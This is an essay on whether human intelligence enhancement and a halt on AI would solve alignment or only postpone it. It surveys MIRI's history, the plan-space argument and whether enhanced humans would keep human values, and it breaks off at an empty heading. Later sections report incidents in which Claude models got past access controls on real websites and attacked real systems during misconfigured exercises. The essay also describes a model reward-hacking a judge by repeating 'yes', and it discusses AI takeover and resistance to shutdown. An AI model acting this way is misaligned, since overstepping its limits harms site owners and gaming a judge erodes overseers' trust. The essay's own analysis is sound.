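# Would smarter humans or more time solve AI alignment, or only postpone the problem?

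## What would it mean to postpone the alignment problem?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence pursue what its makers intend, reliably enough that the system is safe when it is very capable. Some of the people who have worked on it longest think it is beyond today's researchers. They want governments to stop the development of more capable AI until alignment is solved, and they want to use the time to make humans smart enough to solve it. A common reply is that this only postpones the problem, because the task will be as hard in fifty years as it is now and somebody will still have to attempt it. That reply combines several claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

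### The basic terms

Suppose the owner of a block of flats asks the caretaker to cut the heating bill. The caretaker knows without being told that the tenants should not freeze. An AI given the same instruction has only the goals it got from training, which may include nothing beyond lowering the bill. Aligning the AI means making it share the rest of the owner's intention, and keep sharing it even when it is far better than the owner at finding ways to lower the bill.

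Optimization is the search through possible actions or designs for those that score highly on some goal. A navigation app optimizes when it compares routes and returns the fastest. Comparing more routes can turn up a shorter driving time, but it also raises the chance that the chosen route is bad in some way that driving time doesn't measure, such as following a farm track or cutting past a school at pickup time. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing the search to the extremes where such side effects appear. A driver optimizes mildly when she takes the first familiar road that gets her home by seven, even if the farm track would save a few minutes.

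The first critical try is the first use of an AI so powerful that nobody could correct a failure of alignment afterwards. In most science, people can correct a mistake and try again. *Why would making humans smarter help?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of alchemists, who fooled themselves for centuries about turning lead into gold. The rest of humanity survived their mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. They don't expect people to survive a similar mistake with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If its goals were not the ones its makers intended, it could take control and leave them no chance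 to try again.

### The proposal and the objection

The proposal has three steps before anyone builds a superintelligence. The first is a halt, a years- or decades-long enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI. The second is human enhancement, which raises people's cognitive ability by genetic, medical or technical means (supporters often call it human intelligence amplification). In the third, the enhanced researchers work on alignment for as long as it takes.

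Yudkowsky and Soares are firm that enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because they think even people well beyond Einstein's level probably could not design a safe superintelligence under such time pressure. They have in mind a large number of enhanced researchers working for years or decades. The likely timing of AI progress supports them, at least where the enhancement is genetic and has to begin before birth. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, the median answer was nine years (MIRI, 2024). Children conceived at the time of the poll would still be at primary school by then.

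The enhancement they ask for is modest by the standards of science fiction, one or two steps past Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They think alignment may be solvable in principle, but that humans are nowhere near solving it and, at their present level, are poor at knowing whether they have solved it. They are much less sure of enhancement as a remedy than of this diagnosis. They call it very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice, present it as one of several options that deserve funding, and tell readers who dislike the idea that they can still support the halt.

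Two footnotes to MIRI's 2024 strategy update mention whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer, as a form of enhancement or an alternative to it. Part of Soares's case for this route is that a regulator would have trouble recognising when AI development had become safe to resume. He thinks emulation and enhancement carry much lower risks, and that it is clearer what would count as success.

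One objection is that even if the halt holds and the enhancement works, the world could face the same problem thirty years later. The enhanced researchers would still want AI that can do very hard things, because that is what makes it useful. If very hard things require powerful optimization, no matter who or what performs it, then the danger is inherent in the task and the delay will not have removed it. The researchers would still face a first critical try, and the world would have taken on whatever new risks come with altering human minds.

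The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, when he asked whether it would help to develop brain emulation before AI. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, describes two transitions, first to a world with emulations and later to one with AI. The first transition is probably less risky than going straight to AI, but it is unclear whether developing emulation first still helps once the risk of the second transition is added.

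### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that enhancement or delay "only postpones" the alignment problem may mean any of the following.

1. *The problem is no easier in itself.* What an aligned superintelligence has to be like, and what its makers have to get right, is the same after the halt as before it.

2. *People are no likelier to solve it.* Whoever makes the attempt after the halt has the same chance of success as whoever would have made it without one.

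3. *The dangerous step comes later, at the same odds.* The only thing that changes is the date.

Suppose a town sits beside a gorge three hundred metres wide. Its carpenters know how to build timber trestles, but one that long would collapse under the first loaded cart. The council forbids the attempt, sends a generation of young people away to learn about steel cable, and builds a bridge thirty years later. The gorge is still just as wide, so the problem itself is no easier, but the town is now much more likely to get a bridge that stands.

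A delay can make success more likely even if the alignment problem stays just as hard. The chance of success also depends on how able the people working on it are, how long they have had to prepare, and whether a rival forces them to start early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's researchers would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving the first critical try and enhanced researchers would have a 40 per cent chance. Waiting for the enhanced researchers would then cut the chance of disaster from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. Someone who argues that the delay is pointless because the problem gets no easier therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the problem is so hard that no achievable gain in human ability would make a difference, or that the gain in ability brings its own new ways to fail.

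The bridge example is limited because engineers learned to build long bridges partly by studying ones that fell. Alignment researchers can study the failures of weaker systems, but nobody could study a failed first critical try afterward. The example still shows that the three claims need not all be true or false together. Whether they differ in the case of AI depends on human ability and on the task.

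It is also easy to confuse the difficulty of a problem with people's ability to solve it. One consideration in *Superintelligence 27* is that controlling an AI is probably easier when the gap in ability between the AI and its controllers is smaller. Human enhancement narrows that gap by making the controllers more capable, which improves their chance of success. It doesn't make the problem itself easier, because the AI is as capable as before and has to meet the same standard.

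Some people fully accept the third claim and still want the halt. An online forum contributor with the pseudonym "random developer" supports a halt but expects humanity to build a superintelligence eventually and lose control of it. The contributor thinks every mind is a tangle of numbers too messy to align more than approximately. Still, if everyone is going to die, dying ten years later is better, and the contributor puts the gain at 80 billion years of human life (eight billion people, ten years each). "It only postpones the problem" is therefore a weaker complaint than it sounds. People place great value on postponing a death in every other setting, and the complaint denies only that the halt achieves anything beyond postponement.

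None of the three claims covers the possibility that the dangerous step might come sooner, because smarter people could speed up the building of AI along with everything else. This is one reason why the halt and the enhancement need to be assessed separately, even though their best-known advocates propose them together.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of amplifying human intelligence predates the current alarm about AI, though MIRI itself pursued something else for a long time. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued about AI strategy since the field's early days, credits the idea to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Vinge's 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" listed amplifying human intelligence as one possible route to it. In 2004, Dai was already urging MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute,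 to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and to plan for intelligence amplification once the technology arrived. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, discussed repeated rounds of embryo selection as a method in 2009.

MIRI began in 2000 with the opposite instinct. By its own account, its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem. The new plan was to solve that problem and build aligned AI before anyone built unaligned AI. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this plan with human augmentation and tentatively favored working on AI directly. He said he was not strongly confident that aligned AI was either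 easier or safer to achieve than augmentation, and that he might switch jobs if someone found an augmentation technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) argued for making humans smarter before building superintelligent AI. Dai reasoned that there must be some minimum level of intelligence below which people have practically no chance of building an aligned superintelligence. Humans seem barely smart enough to build an unaligned one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the two thresholds were the same. He therefore proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of von Neumann's ability, and trying to delay serious AI projects until they had grown up. He acknowledged that this argument was based on intuition. He added that even if intelligence amplification ended badly, the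 resulting future would at least be more likely to bear some trace of human values.

Luke Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, answered in 2013 with a quick sketch of his own views. He doubted that alignment needed a team with IQs above 200. He thought researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing people doing the easier work of building unaligned AI. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not convinced that either rises reliably with IQ above about 140. He agreed with Dai that humanity was badly placed, but thought it largely lacked time, whereas Dai thought it lacked ability.

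MIRI continued its technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI representative said a main reason was that progress had to start somewhere and nobody else was going to make it. Dai suspects that the case for enhancement first lost momentum in those years because Yudkowsky was so optimistic about building aligned AI directly, though Dai says he has no direct evidence of this.

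The optimism did not last. MIRI began a new research push in 2017, and at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. By late 2021 Yudkowsky was calling the situation grim and could see no way out through hard work alone. In 2023 interviews he said that a pause of a few years would not be enough to solve alignment and that he placed his hopes in human enhancement. He has since summarized his advice as "back off and augment", which he contrasts with backing off to look for a clever theory.

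The institute adopted only part of his position. Its 2024 strategy update made policy and public communication the main priorities and aimed at an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. A footnote in the update attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky the view that people should not even attempt alignment at their present level of ability. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the purpose of the halt more loosely, as giving the world enough time "to find some realistic path forward".

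Yudkowsky continued to make the more specific case in public, including in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. The book and its supplement followed in 2025. Later that year, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2025), summarised Yudkowsky's position as the hope that very smart people will solve alignment once someone has managed to delay AI "unstably". Such a delay could collapse at any moment, so the enhancement would have a deadline that nobody knows.

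## Does the danger lie in the task or in the mind that performs it?

If hard tasks are dangerous no matter who performs them, smarter people and extra time leave the alignment problem unchanged. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, makes the clearest case for this view. In it, the pseudonymous writer Raemon reconstructs a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in which they tried to pin down a point that Yudkowsky kept explaining to other researchers without much success.

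### The argument from plan space

Wentworth's main example is curing cancer. The plan space of this task is the set of all possible plans for doing it, and nearly all of them would fail. Most of the plans that would work involve gathering resources, since money, laboratories and influence help with almost any large undertaking. Most also rely on somebody or something that predicts where its actions will lead and picks the ones that lead to the goal, because that method is simple and works.

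A cancer project can raise money by selling shares or by emptying other people's bank accounts. It can find trial patients by asking for volunteers or by enrolling people without their consent. An instruction to get whatever the project needs takes far fewer words than a full description of what people would object to. A plan that follows only the short instruction will usually do something people object to, so most plans that work are harmful.

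Nothing in this argument refers to an AI. Suppose a laboratory trains an oracle, a system that only answers questions, to be honest and easy to inspect, then asks it for a plan that is likely to cure cancer. The oracle cannot carry out the plan, but the plan comes from the same list, and one that works will probably be harmful. Wentworth suspects that many people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. He thinks they look for the danger in the AI that makes the decisions and overlook "the actual raw difficulty of the search".

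Soares gave a further reason in 2021, in notes on a long written debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A plan that succeeds in many circumstances has to include ways of getting back on course when something interferes. A plan for a company that nearly always succeeds, for instance, must allow for clever competitors and bad luck. People who try to switch an AI off, or to give it a different goal, are also interfering with its plan. Making a plan that overcomes every obstacle except those people takes extra work, and Soares does not expect anyone to get the exception without that work.

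In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Soares argued that for most hard tasks, the oracle could not write out the whole plan for people to read before anyone acted. Even in chess, nobody can write down all of one player's moves before the game, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies and there are far too many possible games to list. Biological research is even harder to plan in full, because the plan would have to state what to conclude from every surprising result that any experiment might produce. A workable plan would instead include steps like running an experiment and then thinking about the result, which a person or an AI would have to do. If an AI does the thinking, people have to align that AI, even if the oracle only wrote the plan. Soares allowed that cancer might be an exception, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure it.

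If all this is right, the objection to human enhancement looks strong. The possible plans for curing cancer will be the same in thirty years, and the same small share of them will be both effective and harmless.

### Reading the plans one by one

A researcher might accept the argument and still propose to read the oracle's plans and throw away the harmful ones. How well this works depends on how rare the good plans are. We can measure rarity in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the remaining candidates in half. Finding one plan among 100 takes about 7 bits, because halving 100 seven times leaves less than one. In general, finding one among N takes log₂ N bits.

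One commenter on the dialogue thought this made the problem look manageable, because if acceptable plans go from one in 100 to one in 100 million, the requirement rises only from 7 bits to 27. Another commenter calculated how that rarity would affect the person reading the plans if she needed ten hours of thought to judge each one.

| Acceptable plans | Bits needed | Average hours of reading | For one reader who never sleeps |
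|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 27 | 1 billion | 114,000 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33 | 100 billion | 11.4 million years |

The number of bits grows slowly while the number of hours grows quickly because a verdict of only "good" or "bad" gives so little information. When only one plan in 100 million is good, a researcher learns almost nothing from finding out that another plan is bad.

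The first commenter replied that a person can do more than accept or reject a plan. They can say which of two bad plans is less bad, and a system can then move step by step toward better ones. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by telling it which of two clumsy hops looked more like one. Telling it thousands of times that it had not yet done a backflip would not have worked.

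A comparison that could go either way supplies up to one bit of information. At best, 27 comparisons would find the one plan in 100 million, which would take 540 hours of reading at twenty hours per comparison. The commenter expected a real system to need far more, most likely between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Even 100,000 comparisons would take only two million hours, which a thousand people working full-time could finish in a year.

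Comparisons save work only when a near miss looks better than a wild miss, which isn't always the case. The critic's counterexample was reversing a hash function, which scrambles data so that an almost correct guess looks as wrong as any other, making comparisons useless. The critic also doubted that comparisons would be enough for plans that each take ten hours to judge. It is hard to say which kind of problem a cancer plan resembles. An investor can usually rank two mediocre business plans, which suggests that real plans are closer to backflips than to hash functions, at least while the judge understands them.

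Comparisons also favor plans that look good to the judge, and she will sometimes be wrong. Suppose she mistakenly approves one in every million harmful plans. If one plan in 100 is acceptable, she approves about 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If only one in 100 million is acceptable, she approves about 100 harmful plans for every good one. A second check helps only where it doesn't have the same blind spots as the first. Smarter judges would make fewer mistakes, so enhancement could improve the odds even if the set of possible plans stayed the same.

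### The work and the engine

Every row of the table assumes some way of producing plans. Several commenters pointed out that "most plans" means nothing until somebody specifies how often each plan comes up. That frequency depends on who or what is searching. Robbing a bank never occurs to an oncologist designing a trial, because she doesn't draw her ideas at random from all possible actions.

Yudkowsky thinks we should "understand the work before understanding the engines". When readers of his debate with Ngo asked what sort of mind he meant, he told them to forget about minds for a while and think about outcome pumps, his name for anything that reliably brings about a particular result. One example would be a machine that rewinds time and replays the day until a patient's scan comes back clean. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but it will still stop on a day when the clinic mixes up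 two patients' files if that day comes up before one with a cure. Yudkowsky's own example is a broken time machine whose outputs always lead to more paperclips. He thinks some of those outputs would be deadly for the same reason a superintelligence's would be, which is that killing whoever might interfere does lead to more paperclips.

Ngo suggested during the debate that a planner might be safer if it only solved imaginary problems. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But somebody could describe the real world to it as its next imaginary problem, and the planner would be dangerous without any change to its internals.

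People often tell him that someone in a particular situation once did this sort of work without the trouble he predicts. He accepts that this can happen, but he wrote that one then has to study the human engine and its circumstances to understand why. He does not expect the same luck from more general engines "that have their dice re-rolled".

The concession matters a great deal for human enhancement. If one kind of engine has done hard work without the usual danger, then the danger depends partly on what does the work. Someone who argues that the problem returns unchanged with enhanced researchers must also assume that enhancing a person gives them a new set of values at random, which is far from obvious. A woman with von Neumann's memory would still have a human brain and a human upbringing, though it would take a separate argument to show that she would keep human values.

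One commenter on Raemon's dialogue suggested that ordinary humans seldom behave like outcome pumps because their goals keep changing. Someone who spends five minutes cleaning the kitchen acts much like a machine for producing clean kitchens, but someone who spends a year looking for a new job often wants a different job by the end. People also revise their goals in response to how others react, so they rarely pursue one fixed goal at the expense of everything else. The commenter added that people tend to blame large-scale misery on scarcity, failures of coordination, or social systems that do have a fixed goal.

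Yudkowsky expects these human irregularities to fade as ability rises. He thinks they were already fading in von Neumann, who helped develop the mathematical theory of preferences and could apply it to himself. Another reader of the debate objected that von Neumann overate all his life and reportedly wrecked a car about once a year.

### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo tested the argument by changing the task. In a comment on the dialogue, he proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other goals, arranged roughly from harmless to alarming:

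- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same form for each task. Yet it clearly fails for chess, since computers have beaten grandmasters for decades without seizing control of anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. He wanted to know where the danger begins between these cases, and why curing cancer should count as dangerous.

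Some commenters answered that even chess is dangerous, because a powerful enough system whose only goal is to beat a grandmaster might drug him. One commenter imagined an oracle that first tells the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about an affair, and loses as gracefully as he can. Ngo agreed that a sufficiently powerful system would do undesirable things when given almost any task, but he was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task, which might be only just good enough at it.

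The chess example is the strongest evidence in the exchange that the searcher matters. Chess is harmless when an ordinary program plays it but might be deadly when a superintelligence does. Because the task is the same, the difference must come from the player and what it can do outside the game.

Ngo hopes that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science will be much better at science than at taking over the world. He has some grounds for this, because evolution shaped humans to survive among rivals and hardly at all to think abstractly, which is why a computer can beat them so easily at chess. An AI shaped differently might surpass people at science while remaining bad at politics. Ngo also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous work falls between most people and Einstein.

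Founding a billion-dollar company is a harder case for Ngo. One commenter granted that a program might make the money by trading shares very well. But if the company has to sell a real product in a crowded industry, the commenter argued, the program must outwit its competitors, and a system that can do that is close to being able to outwit people in general. Ngo replied that such arguments establish too little. They give a reason to expect that some task on the list is dangerous, but they would apply equally well if the first dangerous task were half as hard as founding a company, or ten times as hard.

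Yudkowsky was more accommodating about mathematics than his general argument would suggest. In 2021 he asked Ngo to suppose that proving one very hard theorem, such as the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, would somehow save the world. In that case, he said, he would try to get the proof from a "shallow" system, one that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns through practice without coming to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He thought this might work without disaster, though he was not certain. But he denied that any theorem would save the world, or that getting a machine to prove one had much in common with getting a machine to solve alignment.

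### Theorems and web forms

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem on Ngo's list. He guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day.

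It was the last in a series of results from what Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the craziest six months in the history of mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released more than 700 results at once.

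In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated how an AI might go wrong by imagining one that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. The first AI that actually proved it did nothing of the sort, so Ngo's guess about this task was correct for that AI, and the plan-space argument, applied word for word, led to the wrong conclusion.

The result fits Yudkowsky's allowance less well. He had imagined a narrow system that knew proofs and little else, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and browse the web. Williams quotes Yudkowsky as calling the theorem the one mathematical result named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky also compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams also takes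 seriously the opposite reading, that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

Mathematics also avoids the problem of the reader who has only ten hours, because a proof checker needs none of her time and almost never passes a wrong proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, which ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody had to read those pages to know that the theorem is true, but a plan of that length for curing cancer would have no equivalent checker.

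The tasks that went wrong in 2026 were much easier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did on real websites while searching for information, filling in forms and collecting data. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it reviewed its safeguards.

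A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had covered four more serious cases. Claude models were doing hacking exercises that their instructions described as a simulation with no internet connection, but the exercises were misconfigured, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still attacked. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and did not try to hide what they had done.

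These incidents support part of the plan-space argument. When a task can't be finished without breaking a restriction, a system that keeps trying to finish it will break the restriction, however simple the task. Soares described the same behavior in 2021, in which a plan changes course to get around whatever is in the way. But the incidents don't support the claim that plans that work tend to gather power, because in the hacking cases the models kept to their assignments. A conscientious clerk faced with the same blocked form would have reported that she couldn't complete it. Claude could have done so too, so the searcher is again part of the explanation.

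### Contact with the world

A task's difficulty looks like a poor guide to its danger. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was extraordinarily hard and harmed nobody, while collecting data from a website is easy and led Claude to get past other people's access controls. One commenter on Raemon's dialogue had anticipated this, writing that chess is easy and isolated from the world, and that the Riemann hypothesis is hard but also isolated. Founding a company, in the commenter's view, is hard and entangled with the world, so it probably takes a dangerous system.

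Another commenter explained why isolation should help. If an AI meant to cure cancer can only propose a chemical mixture for a doctor to inject, it could conceivably propose one that takes over the world first, but that mixture would have to contain microscopic robots to carry out the takeover. This is far more complicated than a drug, so a search will almost always find a drug first. The search is more likely to fail by finding a mixture that kills the patient along with the cancer. If the AI can only upload a program to a server, it cannot affect a patient until it has acquired money, helpers or influence, and it could then easily acquire too much. Dangerous plans are therefore rare in the first case and common in the second, even though the goal is the same.

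Isolation has limits, though. The commenter who compared the syringe with the server expected companies to give AI wider access because it is economically valuable, and companies now do sell agents that browse the web. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did in Anthropic's hacking exercises. And Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that no task is purely intellectual, because every output affects the world once somebody acts on it. A person who retypes an AI's design into a laboratory's order form doesn't make the design any safer if she doesn't understand it. Harder tasks make it less likely that she will, so difficulty does matter here.

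After a halt, people would still want AI for the entangled tasks, such as curing diseases and running companies. Acceptable plans for those tasks would be as rare as they are today, so that part of the problem would remain. But enhanced researchers would choose what kind of searcher to build, what it could act on and which tasks to keep away from it, and each choice affects how often a dangerous plan comes up. Yudkowsky thinks the right choices are possible, but that nobody knows how to make them yet and the easiest methods will not make them by default. He told Ngo that somebody with a textbook of simple, working methods from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence to almost any specification, even one that believed two plus two makes five. That person would face the same plan space as everyone else, so the difference would come from how they built the searcher.

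## Would enhanced or emulated humans keep human values?

The makers of an AI have to give it every motive it will have, but enhanced researchers would start with human ones. A girl who is extraordinarily gifted at mathematics still learns to love her brother and to feel ashamed when she lies, much as other children do. If enhanced researchers keep such motives as their abilities grow, the people working on alignment will already want roughly the right things.

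### The "pre-aligned" argument

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. They expect a modestly enhanced person to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us, so other people could still understand her. They think an AI that has learned to sound human would still be very different from people in how it thinks and what it wants.

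Their confidence depends on the researchers being visibly altruistic from the start, gaining intelligence slowly, and working in an institution with well-designed incentives. The researchers would also need only enough ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, so none of them would have to stay sane while their mind grew millions of times larger.

A researcher at the institution may do what suits her own career, just as an estate agent may advise a seller to take a low offer because a quick sale suits the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these familiar conflicts of interest matter far more in a group that is building a superintelligence, and that people can reasonably worry about the group seizing power. They still expect these problems to be easier to manage than a mind nobody understands.

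These conditions are easier to meet with some methods than with others. A project that enhances adults can pick people with long records of generosity, but an embryo has no record. A project that selects embryos would have to wait for the children to grow up and then choose the kind ones for the work, and the unkind ones would be just as clever.

In 2023, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about breeding people for kindness as well as intelligence. He agreed that the starting point was good, since many people are already nice, but he expected strange results in people bred to be nicer than anyone has ever been. Selecting for one trait brings along others that tend to go with it, and human psychology did not evolve to cope with that much niceness.

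### The symmetry objection

A LessWrong commenter objected to Yudkowsky's advice to "back off and augment". If people can become much smarter and stay good, the commenter wrote, it becomes much easier to argue that AI can too. The commenter took the idea from the pseudonymous writer jdp, who had posted a long reply to Soares's *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023).

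According to jdp, the dispute is ultimately about how far we can trust a complex system that nobody can check piece by piece. Soares thinks we can trust such a system far less than a superintelligence would require. But nobody can check a brain that way either. jdp argued that anyone frightened of machines smarter than people should be just as frightened of people with IQs above 300 who still have an ordinary desire for status.

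An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average, and nobody remotely like that has ever lived. People trust a surgeon because they have seen how many others with the same kind of brain behave, including some extremely clever ones, not because they have seen her brain scan. They have no such experience with anyone whose IQ is 300. Another forum commenter remarked that humans don't seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and have more options. This is an impression rather than a study's finding, but it matches common experience. It is decent evidence about someone slightly smarter than von Neumann, but almost none about someone with an IQ of 300. So jdp's objection is strong against extreme enhancement but weak against the modest kind that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

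If enhanced humans stayed good, that could still be a reason for optimism about AI. A defender of Yudkowsky responded by asking where good behavior comes from. If two shop assistants are equally polite, one because he likes people and the other because the manager is watching, customers will notice no difference until the manager leaves. The defender thinks kindness is part of what drives human behavior, so a smarter person should still have it unless someone radically rearranges her brain. An AI's good answers may come from something unrelated to kindness, such as a tendency to produce certain patterns of text. In that case, a more capable version would get better at producing those patterns without becoming kinder.

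One of jdp's experiments shows how this can happen. While training a language model, jdp had a second model judge its writing by answering yes-or-no questions about it. The judge was more likely to answer yes if the text contained the word "yes". The model in training became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally wrote only "yes", over and over. Someone who saw only the early stage might have thought the model was getting friendlier.

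The experiment didn't make jdp pessimistic. Developers can train language models to follow abstract principles such as freedom, which jdp considers strong evidence that the models understand them. To prevent the "yes" failure, jdp would reward good steps as well as good results, which jdp believes is similar to how human brains acquire values. If that is right, an AI could come to have something like real kindness, and the symmetry would hold after all.

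Yudkowsky doubts that a model trained on human writing becomes like the people it imitates. In the 2023 interview, he compared it to an actress, who doesn't turn into the characters she plays. His parents raised him as an Orthodox Jew, but he learned to give the expected answers while taking his real outlook from their science fiction books. The interviewer pointed out that most children keep the religion they grow up with. Yudkowsky replied that the religions we see are the ones that suit humans well enough to keep their followers, and that a religion brought by aliens would lose many more.

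That reply supports the pre-aligned argument, since a human upbringing should suit an enhanced child about as well as it suits any other. It doesn't show that an AI can't come to care about the same things by another path. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry about alien motives seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. One reason is that nobody needs to build an AI whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the extreme. So an AI's starting point might be good enough, even though humans have a better one.

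### Drift and extremes

Someone who starts with good values may still lose them through value drift, a gradual change in what a person or system cares about as their abilities or circumstances change. A doctor who went into medicine to treat the poor may find twenty years later that she mostly cares about her clinic's ranking, though nobody argued her out of her ideals. Enhancement could speed up this drift by giving a person new abilities, company and ideas all at once.

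One forum commenter imagined an enhanced person having realizations more radical than any psychedelic experience and changing her character in ways nobody could predict. The commenter thought such changes might be easier to smooth out in a human than in an AI, but not automatically. Another asked why enhanced people would take any notice of the opinions of those who came before them. Benson-Tilsen also treats value drift as a problem, though he plans to keep working on enhancement because he expects it to lower the risk from AI.

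A deeper version of the worry starts from Yudkowsky's view that human value is fragile, so that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values could produce a worthless future. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what this implies about people. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track through the city, so a passenger going a few stops can take any of them, but the lines later split and can end on opposite sides of the map.

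A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants as little suffering as possible will both support the same hospital. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with happiness and the second might end all life. If such small differences in values are enough to ruin the outcome when power is unlimited, most people's ideal futures would look worthless to most other people.

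Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's values might go astray because its mind will be a messy tangle and because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad values. Carlsmith asks which part of that doesn't apply to humans. He thinks nobody has defended the strong and convenient assumption that people would all come to agree if they thought for long enough. But he also thinks a great many humans would do far better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips, so he doesn't conclude that people are as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI.

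His argument applies to anyone who pushes a single set of values to the limit, whereas alignment researchers only need to report their results honestly and refrain from sabotage. Ordinary scientists mostly manage this despite disagreeing about ethics. But when someone has to decide what the finished superintelligence should want, small disagreements among the researchers could have enormous consequences, whether or not the researchers have been enhanced.

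### Power

Choosing altruistic people may protect the rest of the world less than expected. One forum commenter argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were the worst atrocities in history, and that an imbalance of power did more to cause them than fanaticism did. If so, fairly normal people can do harm when they find that nobody can stop them.

Candidates may also fake good values to pass screening. Someone who wants control of a superintelligence has a strong reason to appear generous, and a smarter candidate will be better at pretending. Candidates' behavior before they knew about the job is harder to fake, so the project would do well to examine it.

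Biology limits enhanced people, who can't make a million copies of themselves in a few hours, as an AI might. They would be few, and raising more would take about twenty years, so everybody else would have time to react. These limits would no longer help once the group controlled a working superintelligence. However, somebody has to have that control whenever an aligned superintelligence gets built. Enhancement makes a group more capable of abusing it, but an unenhanced group would face the same temptation.

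### Human safety problems

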